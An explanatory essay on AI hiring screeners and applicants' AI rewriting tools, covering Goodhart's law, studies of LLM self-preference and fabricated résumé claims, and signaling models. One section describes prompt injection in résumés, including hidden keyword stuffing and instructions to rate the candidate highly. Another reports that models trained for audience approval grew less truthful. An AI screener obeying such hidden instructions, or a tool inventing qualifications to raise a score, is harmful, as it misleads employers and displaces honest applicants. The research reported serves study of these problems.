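# When hiring algorithms and applicants' AI tools adapt to each other: does selection become unreadable?

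## The thought experiment and the hiring process it describes

Automated screening is the use of software to score, rank or reject job applications before a person decides whom to interview. It spread when applications moved online and large employers began to receive more than their staff could read. Applicants can now use a chatbot to tailor a résumé to a particular posting in under a minute. Often one program drafts the application and another processes it, and people in recruitment have started to call this an arms race.

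The screener is the system, usually software, that scores, ranks or rejects applications before a person decides. An applicant-side optimiser is any tool that changes an application to raise the screener's score. In the thought experiment, both are learning systems, and each keeps training against the other. Could an employer still tell from the outcome who can do the job, and could anyone still say why a particular person got it?

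### From posting to interview

In an invented but ordinary case, a large company advertises for a payroll clerk. Dana, who has done payroll work for six years, pastes the posting and her old résumé into a chatbot and asks for a version that fits the job. The new version describes her experience in the posting's vocabulary. She uploads it and answers a few yes/no questions, such as whether she has the legal right to work in the country, and a wrong answer ends the application immediately. Recruiters call these "kill questions", according to *Key findings* from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator.

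Next, the software extracts the text of Dana's file into fields for employers, dates, job titles and skills, and it makes mistakes. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review built around 40 works on recruitment AI, cites a benchmark on which language models could return correctly formatted output with the wrong contents. Extraction has large consequences because no later stage can rank an applicant who was lost at an earlier one.

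Then the screener scores the résumé against the posting. Taleo, an applicant tracking system (the database where an employer keeps its applications), has a feature called Req Rank that orders applicants by how well their résumés match the job description. Recruiters also search the applications for particular skills and titles, as McKelvey Connect's *8 Things You Need To Know About Applicant Tracking Systems* (2022) explained to university students. Newer screeners use neural networks that turn both documents into lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are, or they have a language model compare candidates and write out reasons. Zhao and Wei describe these methods as layers. Methods that need little computation pull a pool of candidates from the database, and more computationally demanding ones re-rank a shrinking set of those candidates. Keyword search and hard filters often remain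 underneath.

A person usually first gets involved at the shortlist. In the arrangement that employers most often described to the ICO, hiring managers look at scores on a dashboard and pick candidates by hand. But *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. Where an employer sets a threshold, a low score can mean rejection before a recruiter is able to look at the application, according to *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers using these tools are probably making some decisions with no meaningful human involvement. Its evidence came from more than 30 employers who volunteered to talk, and who are therefore probably not the most careless.

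If Dana makes the shortlist, her next step may be an asynchronous interview, in which she records answers on an online platform with no interviewer present. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), who ran a field experiment with more than 3,000 job applicants, say that this format is replacing face-to-face interviews and that AI scoring of the answers is widespread. Dana may therefore not reach a human reader or listener until a final interview, and most applicants never get that far. One of the regulator's examples has around 10,000 applications for 100 roles. The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026) attributes the vast majority of rejections to AI filtering.

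Careful reading of every résumé was not the norm before automated screening, so the fair comparison for any screener is a recruiter who skims. Jamie Kohn, a research director at the advisory firm Gartner, told SHRM, the American professional body for human-resources staff, that a recruiter with 200 résumés does not look at all of them, but scans for key words and passes on a small selection.

### How common AI is on each side

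Estimates of how many employers use AI in hiring vary widely, and much of the variation comes from who ran the survey and what they asked. In December 2025, SHRM surveyed human-resources professionals for *The State of AI in HR 2026* (1,908 according to its text, 1,722 according to its methodology note). About 27% reported AI in recruiting. Résumé companies get much higher numbers. Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports a poll of 1,000 American hiring managers by Resume Genius, which sells résumé-writing tools, in which 79% said their companies used AI somewhere in hiring.

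"Somewhere in hiring" can include tasks such as scheduling interviews. Only 35% of the managers in the same poll reported using AI to screen or rank applications, which is the use relevant to the thought experiment. That figure is hard to reconcile with another 2026 survey, in which 65% of hiring managers said that AI rejects applicants before any human review, according to WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026). The headline figure there matches a survey by MyPerfectResume, another résumé-builder company. Both firms benefit when jobseekers believe they must get past a machine to get a job, so their numbers warrant some skepticism.

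SHRM's lower figure, by contrast, needs to be adjusted upward because it counts organisations, not applications. Of organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. Large employers receive more applications, so the share of applications that go through an AI system is probably well above the share of employers that use one.

There is less evidence about applicants. The Austrian job board karriere.at surveyed 1,005 of its own users, and half had used AI to produce application documents, most often cover letters, up from 27% two years earlier, according to APA-OTS's *Bewerbungsunterlagen* (2026). *Robots screening robots* (Stoller, 2026) reports that more than half of candidates use AI to apply and nearly 90% of companies use it to screen, but gives no source for either figure. A reasonable reading is that about half of applicants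 have tried these tools and that a substantial minority of employers, mostly large ones, let software rank people. The thought experiment also requires more than using AI, because someone who asks a chatbot to tidy a cover letter is not training anything.

### What a score measures

Screeners score documents and don't observe ability directly. The score rests on a proxy, which is something measurable that the employer uses in place of the ability it cares about, such as how well a résumé matches a posting. Proxies can work well because, for example, people who have run a payroll are more likely to use the word "payroll" than people who have not.

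Gaming means raising the proxy without raising the ability it stands for. If an applicant who has never run a payroll adds the word "payroll" six times, the match improves but the applicant's ability doesn't. Dana, however, did payroll work for six years, which her old résumé called "office duties", so the employer learns something true from the chatbot's version that the old one left out. The same kind of edit by the same tool can add information or destroy it, but the screener registers only a higher match either way. Much of the disagreement about applicants' AI tools is about which happens more often.

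Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people or systems gain by scoring well on it. Its variants differ in how the link between measure and target breaks, but the basic version is enough to raise the worry about hiring. An employer that selects on keyword match gives every applicant a reason to improve their keyword match, including applicants who lack the skills the keywords describe.

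### The thought experiment

An applicant with ability *q* submits an application *x*, and the screener gives it a score *s(x)*. Applicants and the screener take turns adapting to each other.

On the applicants' turn, the scoring rule stays fixed while the optimiser searches for the version of *x* with the highest *s(x)* and submits it. On the employer's turn, the applications stay fixed. The employer hires high scorers, watches how they perform in the job, and adjusts *s* to predict performance from current applications. This adjustment, called retraining, refits the screener on data from applicants who have already adapted to its earlier version. The applicants' side then responds to the new rule, and the turns continue without end. Each move is a best response, the choice that serves one side best given what the other side is doing.

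The optimiser changes applicants' documents but not their ability, *q*. The outcome would be much better if applicants responded to a new scoring rule by learning payroll software. In this set-up, only the employer's checks keep the optimiser from making false claims. The key quantity is informativeness, or how closely the score tracks ability, measured by the correlation between *s* and *q* across applicants. A correlation of 1 means that the score tracks ability perfectly, and 0 means that the two have no linear relationship.

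Erol, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Synapse*, built the applicants' half of this process in the laboratory. Their system treats résumé writing as a black-box optimisation problem, meaning it needs the screener's scores but no knowledge of how the screener works. A language model proposes changes, an evolutionary search procedure selects among them by score, and the cycle repeats. Scores climbed steadily and ended more than 60% higher across the profiles tested, although the people behind those profiles had not changed. The recommender supplying the scores was part of the researchers' own system and did not adapt, so the experiment covers only the applicants' side of the adaptation.

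### The design it borrows

The picture of two learners improving against each other comes from the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which the computer scientist Ian Goodfellow devised in 2014 to make computers produce realistic images. MIT Technology Review's *The GANfather* (2018) compares it to a contest between a picture forger and an art detective. One neural network, the generator, produces fake images, and another, the discriminator, receives a mixture of fake and genuine images and tries to tell which are which. The generator adjusts its parameters according to how well its fakes passed, and the discriminator improves in turn. Ideally, this continues until the discriminator can no longer tell the fakes from the genuine images. But GANs have a reputation for being unstable, and whether training converges or keeps cycling depends on the details.

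Employers get less feedback on their decisions than a discriminator does. A discriminator gets the correct answer for every image it judges, because the programmer knows which images came from the generator. An employer learns how people perform only if it hires them, and then slowly. A screener that wrongly marks down career gaps could therefore do so for years, because the employer never sees how the applicants it rejected would have performed. Zhao and Wei note that clicks are plentiful while offers and hires are sparse and delayed, and they warn against treating unobserved outcomes as failures. Performance can be hard to measure even for people who are hired. In a field experiment they describe, with 70,884 applications, performance records existed for only some of those hired.

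Unlike a forger and a detective, the two sides of a job market also share an interest. Dana gains little from a job she will lose during probation, and the employer gains little from hiring her for it. Zhao and Wei call recruitment reciprocal for a related reason, which is that a match needs both sides to want it. The overlap is partial, because someone with rent due will often prefer a job they do badly to no job. Still, some applicants want the screener to judge them correctly, whereas a generator is always trained to fool the discriminator.

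The two designs also differ in what counts as success. Engineers train a GAN to get a good forger, so they hope the discriminator will end up guessing. An employer needs a screener that can tell applicants apart, so a screener that guesses has failed. What happens to GAN discriminators won't necessarily happen to hiring screeners, because how far the analogy holds depends on what the screener examines. Text that resembles a competent person's résumé is easy to produce, but preparing a correct set of accounts under supervision takes some competence.

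### Three meanings of "unreadable"

People who worry that selection will become unreadable tend to treat three separate failures as one. Each can occur without the others and has its own test.

Selection is uninformative when applicants' scores no longer correlate with their ability. Suppose every applicant for the payroll job uses a good optimiser and all the scores land between 94 and 96. Dana scores 95 and loses to an applicant who scored 96 but has never prepared a payslip. Every résumé reads well and the scoring rule is public, but the ranking doesn't reflect ability.

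Selection is opaque when nobody can give the true reasons for it. Imagine a screener that picks good clerks year after year by combining thousands of features of each application. The recruiter tells Dana that she lacked experience, because that sounds right, but her score depended on a pattern in her dates and phrasing that nobody has noticed. A lottery, by contrast, is easy to explain, but its results carry no information about the applicants.

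A document is illegible when it scores well with a machine but no longer makes sense to a human reader. To test for this, it is enough to have a person read the document. An optimiser that isn't rewarded for readability might produce "payroll ledger reconcile payroll certified ledger" because it scores better than any sentence. The screener could still pick able clerks if able clerks' tools happened to produce better strings, and an engineer might be able to trace the score. But a hiring manager who opened the file would learn nothing from it.

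### An interview with no applicant

Before the current generation of language models, the technology forecaster Sami Makelainen and colleagues at a large telecommunications company ran a crude test in which a leading AI video-interview platform interviewed a digital human, a computer-generated figure with a face and a voice. Makelainen reports in *The looming AI arms race in hiring* that the platform did not detect that the candidate was artificial and gave it final scores in line with those of human candidates.

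Makelainen gives no number of interviews and no scores, so this is a first-hand anecdote. It is also old, since the language model he suggests adding to improve the trick is GPT-3. Detecting a synthetic candidate is a different task from judging who would make a good clerk, so a platform that fails to detect one could still rank real people sensibly. Still, the result is uncomfortable because a candidate with no capacity to do the job received an ordinary score. Makelainen adds that some such systems would rate a speaker's English as "good" when the answers were in German, which suggests that they were scoring manner more than content. He also says that the software vendors discouraged hiring managers from watching the recordings.

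Neither machine learned anything from the encounter. Makelainen predicted that if they did, employers would add checks for artificial candidates, artificial candidates would improve in response, and an applicant's agent could adjust its smiles, laughter and eye contact to whatever raised its score.

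## How applicants' tools raise a screening score

Most applicants who use AI change only their documents. Some changes are entirely honest, and others add text that human readers aren't meant to see. All of them can raise a score, but for different reasons, and an employer might welcome some edits and want to block others.

### Clearer wording

The mildest edit keeps every fact and changes only how the résumé presents them. A chatbot fixes Dana's grammar, splits a dense paragraph into bullet points and moves her payroll work to the top. Software is then more likely to extract the right job titles and dates, and a human reader finds the relevant lines sooner.

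This kind of help can benefit both applicants and employers. The economist John Horton describes a field experiment in an online labour market with nearly half a million jobseekers, some of whom got algorithmic help with their writing. Those who got help were 8% more likely to be hired, and there was no evidence that employers were less satisfied. The researchers think good writing in that market made ability easier for employers to see, rather than being a sign of ability in itself.

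Screening software can also react to wording that carries no information about ability. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) made up 102 candidates for 17 occupations, with known differences in competence, and wrote each candidate's résumé in five versions: plain bullet points, wordier text, prose paragraphs, the polished style of an AI tool, and text slightly garbled as if by file conversion. An automatic check removed any version that had lost a required fact or gained a skill. Each screener then scored every résumé separately, and the researchers compared the scores in pairs.

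The language-model screeners changed their verdict on roughly 29% to 46% of the pairs when only the presentation changed. The best one, an open model from Meta, put the stronger candidate first 78% of the time but still changed 30% of its verdicts. About a fifth of the pairs were between equally competent candidates, where a change matters little to the employer. All the models were small, so a large commercial screener may well be more consistent. Two keyword scorers changed only 4% to 5% of their verdicts, but the rewrites were designed to keep many of the key phrases, and these scorers put the stronger candidate first less than half the time.

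Chen and Xiao counted changes in either direction, so their result doesn't show that polish raises a score. Tests of commercial products suggest that it often does. *Humanless Resources?*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in July 2026, reports that generic AI-written CVs scored higher than human-written ones on two recruitment platforms, even though the AI versions lacked obvious information. Identical CVs also got different scores on different attempts, so a rise in score after one edit may be noise.

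### When the same model writes and judges

Part of the advantage of AI prose may depend on which model evaluates it. Self-preference is a language model's tendency to rate its own text above equivalent text from other writers. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, measured it with 2,245 résumés that jobseekers had written before chatbots became common. A language model read each résumé without its opening summary and wrote a new one within a fixed range of lengths. The same model then compared its summary with the jobseeker's and judged which was stronger.

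Both summaries described the same career, so a neutral judge would have picked each about half the time unless the AI's version was better written. To allow for that, the researchers controlled statistically for features such as length, tone and vocabulary, and for how closely the summary matched the rest of the résumé. The larger models still showed a bias of 67% to 82%, measured as the probability of picking their own summary minus the probability of picking the human one. GPT-4o had the highest bias, at 82%, which means that with writing quality held equal it would pick its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%.

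Statistical controls can't capture everything that makes writing good, so Xu and colleagues also recruited 18 people to compare summaries from three of the models. All three models favoured their own summaries even when the human judges thought the jobseeker's version was better.

The researchers simulated hiring in 24 occupations to see how this could affect a shortlist. Each pool held five candidates in two versions, one with the human summary and one with the model's, and the model chose four of the ten. Candidates who had used the screener's own model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than those with human-written summaries. The gap was widest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. Real pools don't contain everyone twice, though, and half the entries in these pools came from the screener's own model, so the percentages suggest a sizeable effect but may not match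 its size in real hiring.

Dana probably has little reason to find out which model the employer uses. When Xu and colleagues had models compare their own summaries with another model's, their preference for their own was much weaker and less consistent, and GPT-4o tended to pick DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own. A larger test on newer models supports this. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), 11 models wrote cover letters for 500 candidates, and nine of those models scored the results. When the screener also saw the CV, the strongest self-preference was 0.22 points on a ten-point scale, compared with an average gap of 2.25 points between strong and middling candidates scored on their CVs alone.

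The choice of tool still had some effect in that test. In the worst pairing of writer and screener, it excluded about two of every 25 strong candidates. Small models that run free on a laptop did worst with every screener that judged the letters alone, so applicants who can't pay for a better tool are at a slight disadvantage. Pagan and colleagues traced most of these differences to measurable features of the writing, such as readability and closeness to the job advertisement, and found little sign of a hidden "fingerprint" that models recognise. All their letters were written by AI, so they did not test for the large bias that Xu and colleagues found when comparing AI and human prose. Together, the studies suggest that applicants gain a lot from using any capable chatbot, and that guessing which one the screener favours adds little.

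Xu and colleagues also tried two simple fixes. First, they instructed the screener not to consider whether a human or an AI had written the text. Second, they took a majority vote of the screener and two much smaller models that showed little self-preference.

| Screener | Bias before | With the instruction | With the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
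| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The instruction worked well on one model and only modestly on the other two. The panel seems to be the better fix, though part of the improvement would occur even if the extra judges voted at random. If the two extra judges voted by coin toss, they would outvote the large model a quarter of the time, which alone would halve its measured bias, from 82% to 41% for GPT-4o. The real panels reduced bias more than that. But the test measured only bias, and a panel that is less biased because two weak models can outvote a strong one may be worse at choosing candidates.

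### Mirroring the posting

The next step away from plain description is to adopt the employer's vocabulary, as Dana's chatbot did with her "office duties". A keyword screener then counts more matches, so the score goes up.

Screeners that compare meaning respond to the same edit in a less obvious way. The lists of numbers that they compare, *r* for the résumé and *p* for the posting, work like arrows in a space with many dimensions. Texts on similar subjects get arrows that point in similar directions. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between them:

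cos(*r*, *p*) = (*r* · *p*) / (|*r*| |*p*|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the two lists' entry-by-entry products, and dividing by the lengths of the arrows makes the score depend only on their direction. A score of 1 means that the arrows point the same way. Each sentence about payroll tends to turn Dana's arrow toward the posting's, while a paragraph about her years coaching swimmers tends to turn it away. A tool can therefore raise the score just by deleting true material unrelated to the job.

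Mirroring is honest as long as the applicant did what the new words describe. But a chatbot often has only the old résumé and the posting, so it can't tell whether "office duties" meant six years of payroll or six years of filing. If it is told to fit the posting, "payroll" is the guess that scores better, and for Dana it happens to be true.

Some tools rewrite a résumé repeatedly to raise its score. *Grounded Optimization* (2026) describes one that scores a résumé against the job posting, rewrites it and scores it again. If the score hasn't improved enough, the tool repeats the rewrite, up to five times. Its designers evidently expected this process to produce made-up claims. They put the heaviest checks on the work-experience section, where most of these claims occur, and barred the tool from changing education entries.

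### Invented content

Inventing a qualification raises a score just as describing a real one does, because the screener scores only the text. An applicant can do this deliberately, but a chatbot can also do it unasked. *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (2026) tested automated rewriting on résumés with names and contact details removed for privacy. The system invented some of the missing details. The paper also warns that an invented certification can end up in interview questions, because the program that writes them will treat it as real. The applicant may then practise answers about a certification they don't have.

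The best measurement of how much invented content affects rankings comes from *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment* (Pappalardo, December 2026). The study simulated ten successive rounds of résumé rewriting, using real résumés and job postings from before ChatGPT. It covered eight occupations and used three open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), with four ways of prompting them. The similarity between résumé and posting stood in for an automated screener's score.

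Rewriting made each résumé look like a better match and made competing résumés more alike. In a pool of 20 applicants, one round of rewriting also replaced more than half of the original top five. Choosing five applicants at random would replace three-quarters of them on average, so one round caused at least two-thirds as much turnover as random selection.

Pappalardo then had every rewritten sentence checked against the original résumé, and 37% to 74% of them contained something that the original did not support. Some of these sentences could still be true, for example if Dana's old résumé said "office duties", the new one says "payroll", and she did handle payroll. Nobody corrected the drafts in the simulation, whereas in real use Dana would read hers and could remove the certificate she never earned, though it is unclear how many applicants would read that carefully.

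Removing or replacing the unsupported material eliminated nearly all of the improvement in match, so very little of the gain came from better descriptions of what the original résumés contained. This is the study's most discouraging result for anyone who hopes that these tools mostly help honest people describe themselves. But it applies to models working from a résumé alone, and a chatbot that first asked Dana about her office duties might do much better.

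More than a third of the original top five stayed displaced even after the clean-up. This can happen when the average gain has gone, because a ranking depends on small differences between applicants, and those can stay changed after the average returns to its old level.

Suppose Dana scored 0.62 and took the fifth place, and the next applicant scored 0.60. Rewriting raises both scores to about 0.75. Removing the invented details lowers them again, but now Dana scores 0.60 and the other applicant scores 0.62. Their average is the same as before, but Dana has lost the fifth place to the other applicant.

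The scores don't return to where they started because removing the invented claims doesn't restore the original résumé. The remaining sentences have new wording and perhaps a new emphasis, and the rewriting may have dropped true details. When scores are closely bunched, changes of that size are enough to reorder applicants. Chen and Xiao's experiment makes this explanation plausible, since their screeners changed many verdicts when the facts had not changed.

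Checking facts is therefore worthwhile, but it won't restore the ranking an employer would have seen without AI. Whether that is a loss depends on how good the old ranking was. The original top five had the résumés that most resembled the posting, but they weren't necessarily the best workers. Some of those displaced may have ranked highly at first because their wording happened to match the posting.

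### Text aimed at the machine

The most extreme tactic is prompt injection, in which applicants add text meant only for the software, to steer an AI screener rather than inform it. The text may be an explicit instruction, such as an order to rate the candidate highly. This can work because a language model receives the employer's instructions and the applicant's document in the same stream of text and doesn't always distinguish between them. The text may also be hidden professional content, such as a list of skills that a keyword or similarity score will count but a recruiter won't see.

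*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides a decent estimate of how common prompt injection is in résumés. The researchers searched 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment-software company, and flagged 2,030, or about 1%. The rates were similar in the company's two collections, at 1.19% in a recent set from its matching product and 0.91% in a set that goes back to 2019 and comes from several employers' tracking systems.

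In more than 90% of the flagged résumés, the hidden text contained no explicit instruction. The study's percentages and counts imply that roughly 140 résumés, or about one in 1,400, tried to instruct the software. Such instructions attract the most attention but are very rare. The common trick is hidden keyword stuffing, which some applicants were already using in 2019, before language models were common among employers.

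Zhang and colleagues call their 1% a conservative lower bound, which seems a little too confident. Their own manual checks found that about one in seven of the detector's flags was a false alarm, which lowers the true figure. They also inspected 100 résumés that their software had passed as clean and found nothing hidden, but a sample that small could easily miss something present in one or two of every hundred, so the true figure could also be higher. Around 1% is a fair estimate, though the true figure could be further above it than below.

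In the long-running collection, the share of résumés with hidden text was between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the recent set, it fell from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. The researchers suspect that publicity about prompt injection drove the rise and that fear of getting caught drove the fall, but they didn't test either idea. The number of résumés with hidden text kept growing in the recent set because total applications grew faster than the rate fell.

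Hidden text is a nuisance that affects about one application in a hundred. Perhaps half of applicants have tried ordinary chatbots, which add unsupported claims to the visible text. Pappalardo's figures suggest that this happens in a large share of the sentences chatbots rewrite. These visible claims look much more likely than hidden text to spoil the ranking.

### Prompting a model and training one to win

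Nearly everything so far involves prompting, which means giving instructions to an already trained model. Dana's chatbot writes what generally passes for a good résumé. It receives no data on whether she reached the interview, and the next applicant gets the same model. A tool that rescores its drafts goes further by keeping whichever version scored better, as Erol and colleagues' laboratory system does. But even that system improves one document at a time, and its underlying language model does not change.

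Training changes the model itself, adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it produces more of whatever won before. The thought experiment assumes that applicants' tools are trained this way. The closest experiment comes from outside hiring. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over audiences in sales, elections and social media.

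In the sales version, a model wrote two pitches from a real product description. Another language model, playing 20 different customers, generated each customer's comments and choice of pitch. The researchers then trained the first model to write more like the pitches most customers preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments, so that it could learn which parts of a pitch had worked. Afterwards, they used a language model to check the pitches for claims that misrepresented the product.

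After training with the first method, Llama's pitches beat the untrained model's about 56% of the time, and the share with misrepresentations rose from 2.28% to 2.41%. With the second method, the win rate was almost the same, and the share with misrepresentations rose to 2.60%, a relative increase of 14%. The paper's abstract pairs the first method's gain with the second method's rise in misrepresentation, which makes the tradeoff look clearer than it was. In one example, the untrained model didn't mention what a watch case was made of, while the version trained on comments said it was soft, flexible silicone, a material the product description didn't mention.

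Harmful content rose in nine of ten comparisons across the three settings, even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. The exception was Llama on social media, where disinformation fell. In the sales setting, Qwen gained almost nothing from training, yet its misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43% under the first method. If false claims alone won customers, Qwen should have sold more. Training for approval seems to make models less truthful, but it is less clear that the false claims make the pitches succeed.

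The same basic incentive exists in job applications. Like El and Zou's simulated customers, a screener judges a text without being able to check it, so training an applicant's tool on the screener's verdicts would reward convincing false claims as much as convincing true ones, even if nobody intended to deceive. Training may also make the text more persuasive to human readers. When El and Zou showed real people pairs of sales texts, the people chose the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases.

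The size of the effect in sales pitches doesn't apply to résumés. Misrepresentation in the pitches stayed below 3% even after training, whereas Pappalardo's models, which weren't trained to win anything, produced unsupported material in at least 37% of rewritten sentences. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, since one counts misleading pitches and the other counts sentences that go beyond a source. But they suggest that résumé tools can invent a lot without being trained to win, and that such training would add to an existing problem.

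False claims also carry a risk for applicants that was absent from El and Zou's sales task, where customers could not return the watch case. An applicant whose résumé lists a made-up certificate may have to discuss it in an interview or produce it on the first day, so she has a reason to restrain her tool.

The other obstacle is a lack of feedback. The simulated customers judged every pitch immediately and gave reasons. A jobseeker sends out dozens of applications and hears little back, often weeks later, which is far too little to train a model on. A résumé service with a hundred thousand customers could get more. It could ask them who got interviews and train on the answers, or build an imitation screener to score every draft within seconds.

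## What gaming does to the information in a score

Gaming destroys information in a score when it changes who ranks above whom. A company that shortlists 100 people out of 10,000 needs the applicants ranked in the right order. If every score rises by the same amount, the order doesn't change and the employer isn't harmed. How much information is lost depends on how unevenly applicants game, and on whether the strong or weak applicants game most.

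### Ability, noise and gaming

Suppose an applicant's score is the sum of three parts:

*s* = *q* + *e* + *g*

Here *q* is ability, *e* is noise (anything that moves a score by luck, such as a date the software misread) and *g* is whatever gaming adds. Let ability and noise each have a variance of 1 and be unrelated to each other. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. If gaming is also unrelated to both and has a standard deviation of σ, the correlation between score and ability is

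corr(*s*, *q*) = 1 / √(2 + σ²)

The 2 in the formula is the variance of ability plus the variance of noise. With no gaming, the correlation is 0.71. It is still 0.71 if everyone games by the same amount, however large, because σ, the standard deviation of gaming across applicants, is then zero. If σ is 1, 2 or 5, the correlation falls to 0.58, 0.41 or 0.19.

If an employer shortlists the top 1% of 10,000 applicants by score, and all three parts of the score follow bell curves, the shortlist's average ability in standard deviations above the mean is 2.67 times the correlation between score and ability. At a correlation of 0.71, that is about 1.9, the level of someone better than 97 in 100 applicants. At 0.41 it is 1.1, or better than 86 in 100, and at 0.19 it is 0.5, or better than about 70 in 100. Even when gaming varies five times as much as ability, the employer does better than by choosing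 at random, but it loses most of the benefit of having 10,000 applicants.

Gaming lowers the correlation most when the score was good to begin with, and a starting correlation of 0.71 is probably high for a résumé score. With ten times as much noise variance, the correlation would start at 0.30, and gaming with a standard deviation of 1 would lower it only to 0.29.

A score carries less information about ability when some applicants use a tool than when all of them do. Suppose a tool adds exactly 2 points to the score of anyone who uses it, and use is unrelated to ability. The correlation between score and ability is 0.71 when nobody or everybody uses the tool, 0.65 when a tenth or nine-tenths do, and 0.58 when half do. Surveys suggest that about half of applicants have tried AI tools, which is the worst level of adoption in this example.

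Universal use of AI tools by applicants is harmless only while their scores can still rise. If a screener counts how many of ten required skills appear in a résumé, and every applicant's chatbot includes all ten, all the applicants get the same score.

The shortlist figures also depend on the assumption of bell curves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the damage from optimising a measure depends critically on how often the gap between measure and goal is extremely large. For example, suppose that 1% of applicants, of all abilities, know a trick that adds 10 points, and nobody else games. The correlation between score and ability is 0.58, the same as with bell-curve gaming of standard deviation 1, so an employer that checked only the correlation would miss the difference. With bell-curve gaming, the top 1% of scorers would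 average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean in ability, but here the people who know the trick take nearly every place in the top 1%, and their average ability is the same as the whole pool's.

### When gaming goes with ability

So far, gaming has had nothing to do with ability, which is unlikely to be exactly true. Suppose instead that

*g* = *b* × *q* + *u*

where *u* is the part of gaming unrelated to ability, with a standard deviation of 1. A positive *b* means that stronger applicants game more. The correlation becomes (1 + *b*) / √((1 + *b*)² + 2).

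| How applicants game | Correlation of score with ability | Average ability of the top 1% (standard deviations above the mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all, or all equally | 0.71 | 1.9 |
| Unrelated to ability, σ = 1 | 0.58 | 1.5 |
| Unrelated to ability, σ = 2 | 0.41 | 1.1 |
| Unrelated to ability, σ = 5 | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| Stronger applicants game more, *b* = 1 | 0.82 | 2.2 |
| Weaker applicants game more, *b* = −0.5 | 0.33 | 0.9 |
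| Weaker applicants game more, *b* = −1 | 0 | 0 |

At *b* = 1 the score is more informative than it would be if nobody gamed. This requires the best applicants to get the most out of their tools, which is possible, since an experienced payroll clerk knows which software to mention and has more real work for a chatbot to describe. But *b* has to exceed about 0.41 before the gain makes up for the random part of gaming.

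At *b* = −0.5, weaker applicants game more, perhaps because they have more gaps to cover or because repeated rejections have made them try harder. Strong applicants who expect an interview anyway may not bother.

The case of *b* = −1, in which extra gaming exactly cancels the shortfall in ability, is what a tool would produce if it wrote the ideal résumé for a posting no matter who was applying. The tool adds a lot to a weak résumé and little to a strong one, so both end up at the same level. The applicants don't need to be dishonest, or even to know how much the tool added. The simulated rewriting that made competing résumés more alike was a step in this direction. Below −1, weaker applicants tend to score higher than stronger ones, so the correlation between score and ability is negative and the employer would do better to choose at random.

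### Signals that cost weaker applicants more

Strong applicants have a reason to do more of something if it costs them less than it costs weaker applicants. Spence (1973) built the classic model of this in *Job Market Signaling*, using education as the example. An employer can't distinguish workers worth 1 to it from workers worth 2. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive group *y* and the more productive group *y*/2, counting time, effort and money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else.

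Less productive workers skip the education if 1 > 2 − *y*\*, and more productive workers get it if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold whenever *y*\* is between 1 and 2. With *y*\* at 1.5, a less productive worker gets 1 by skipping the education and 0.5 by studying, while a more productive worker gets 1 by skipping it and 1.25 by studying. Only the productive workers study, so the employer's belief about education is correct, even though education in the model teaches workers nothing.

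A signal separates applicants only if it costs the more productive ones less, which Spence calls a critical assumption. If it costs everyone the same, applicants facing the same wage offer all make the same choice, and the employer learns nothing from it.

In Spence's model, a signal fails when it costs both groups the same, because any requirement worth meeting for one group is then worth meeting for the other. A low cost alone doesn't ruin it. If a tool cut both groups' costs by nine-tenths, the employer could still separate them by requiring ten times as much education, with *y*\* somewhere between 10 and 20. Chatbots make cover letters equally easy for both groups, since a decent letter takes about a minute whether the clerk is strong or weak. They also reduce the effort involved, and an employer can't make up for that by asking for a letter ten times as good.

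How much an employer loses depends on what the signal used to track. Spence points out that one kind of ability can make a signal easier to produce while another does not, so the same signal may work for some jobs and not for others. Before chatbots, a fluent letter might have taken a good writer an hour and a poor writer an evening. That difference was useful to a company hiring a press officer, but probably much less useful to a company hiring a payroll clerk.

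Losing a signal also saves applicants what they spent to send it. If the two groups in the example are the same size, an employer that ignored education would pay everyone the average, 1.5. Both groups would be better off than under signalling, where the less productive workers get 1 and the more productive ones keep 1.25 after paying for their education. This comparison leaves out what an employer gains by matching people to the right jobs, which is the main point of screening, but it's a reason not to treat the old cover letter as pure benefit.

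### Effort that fools nobody

Applicants can be stuck putting effort into a signal that no longer separates them. Bengt Holmström analysed this kind of trap in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999). In his model, a worker's output is the sum of ability, effort and luck, and the employer observes only the total. The employer can work out how much effort someone in that position would sensibly make and subtracts it when judging ability, so the effort misleads nobody. But a worker who stopped making it would look less able than they are, because the employer would still subtract it. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu 2018) fixed some mathematical errors in the paper and found its results qualitatively unchanged.

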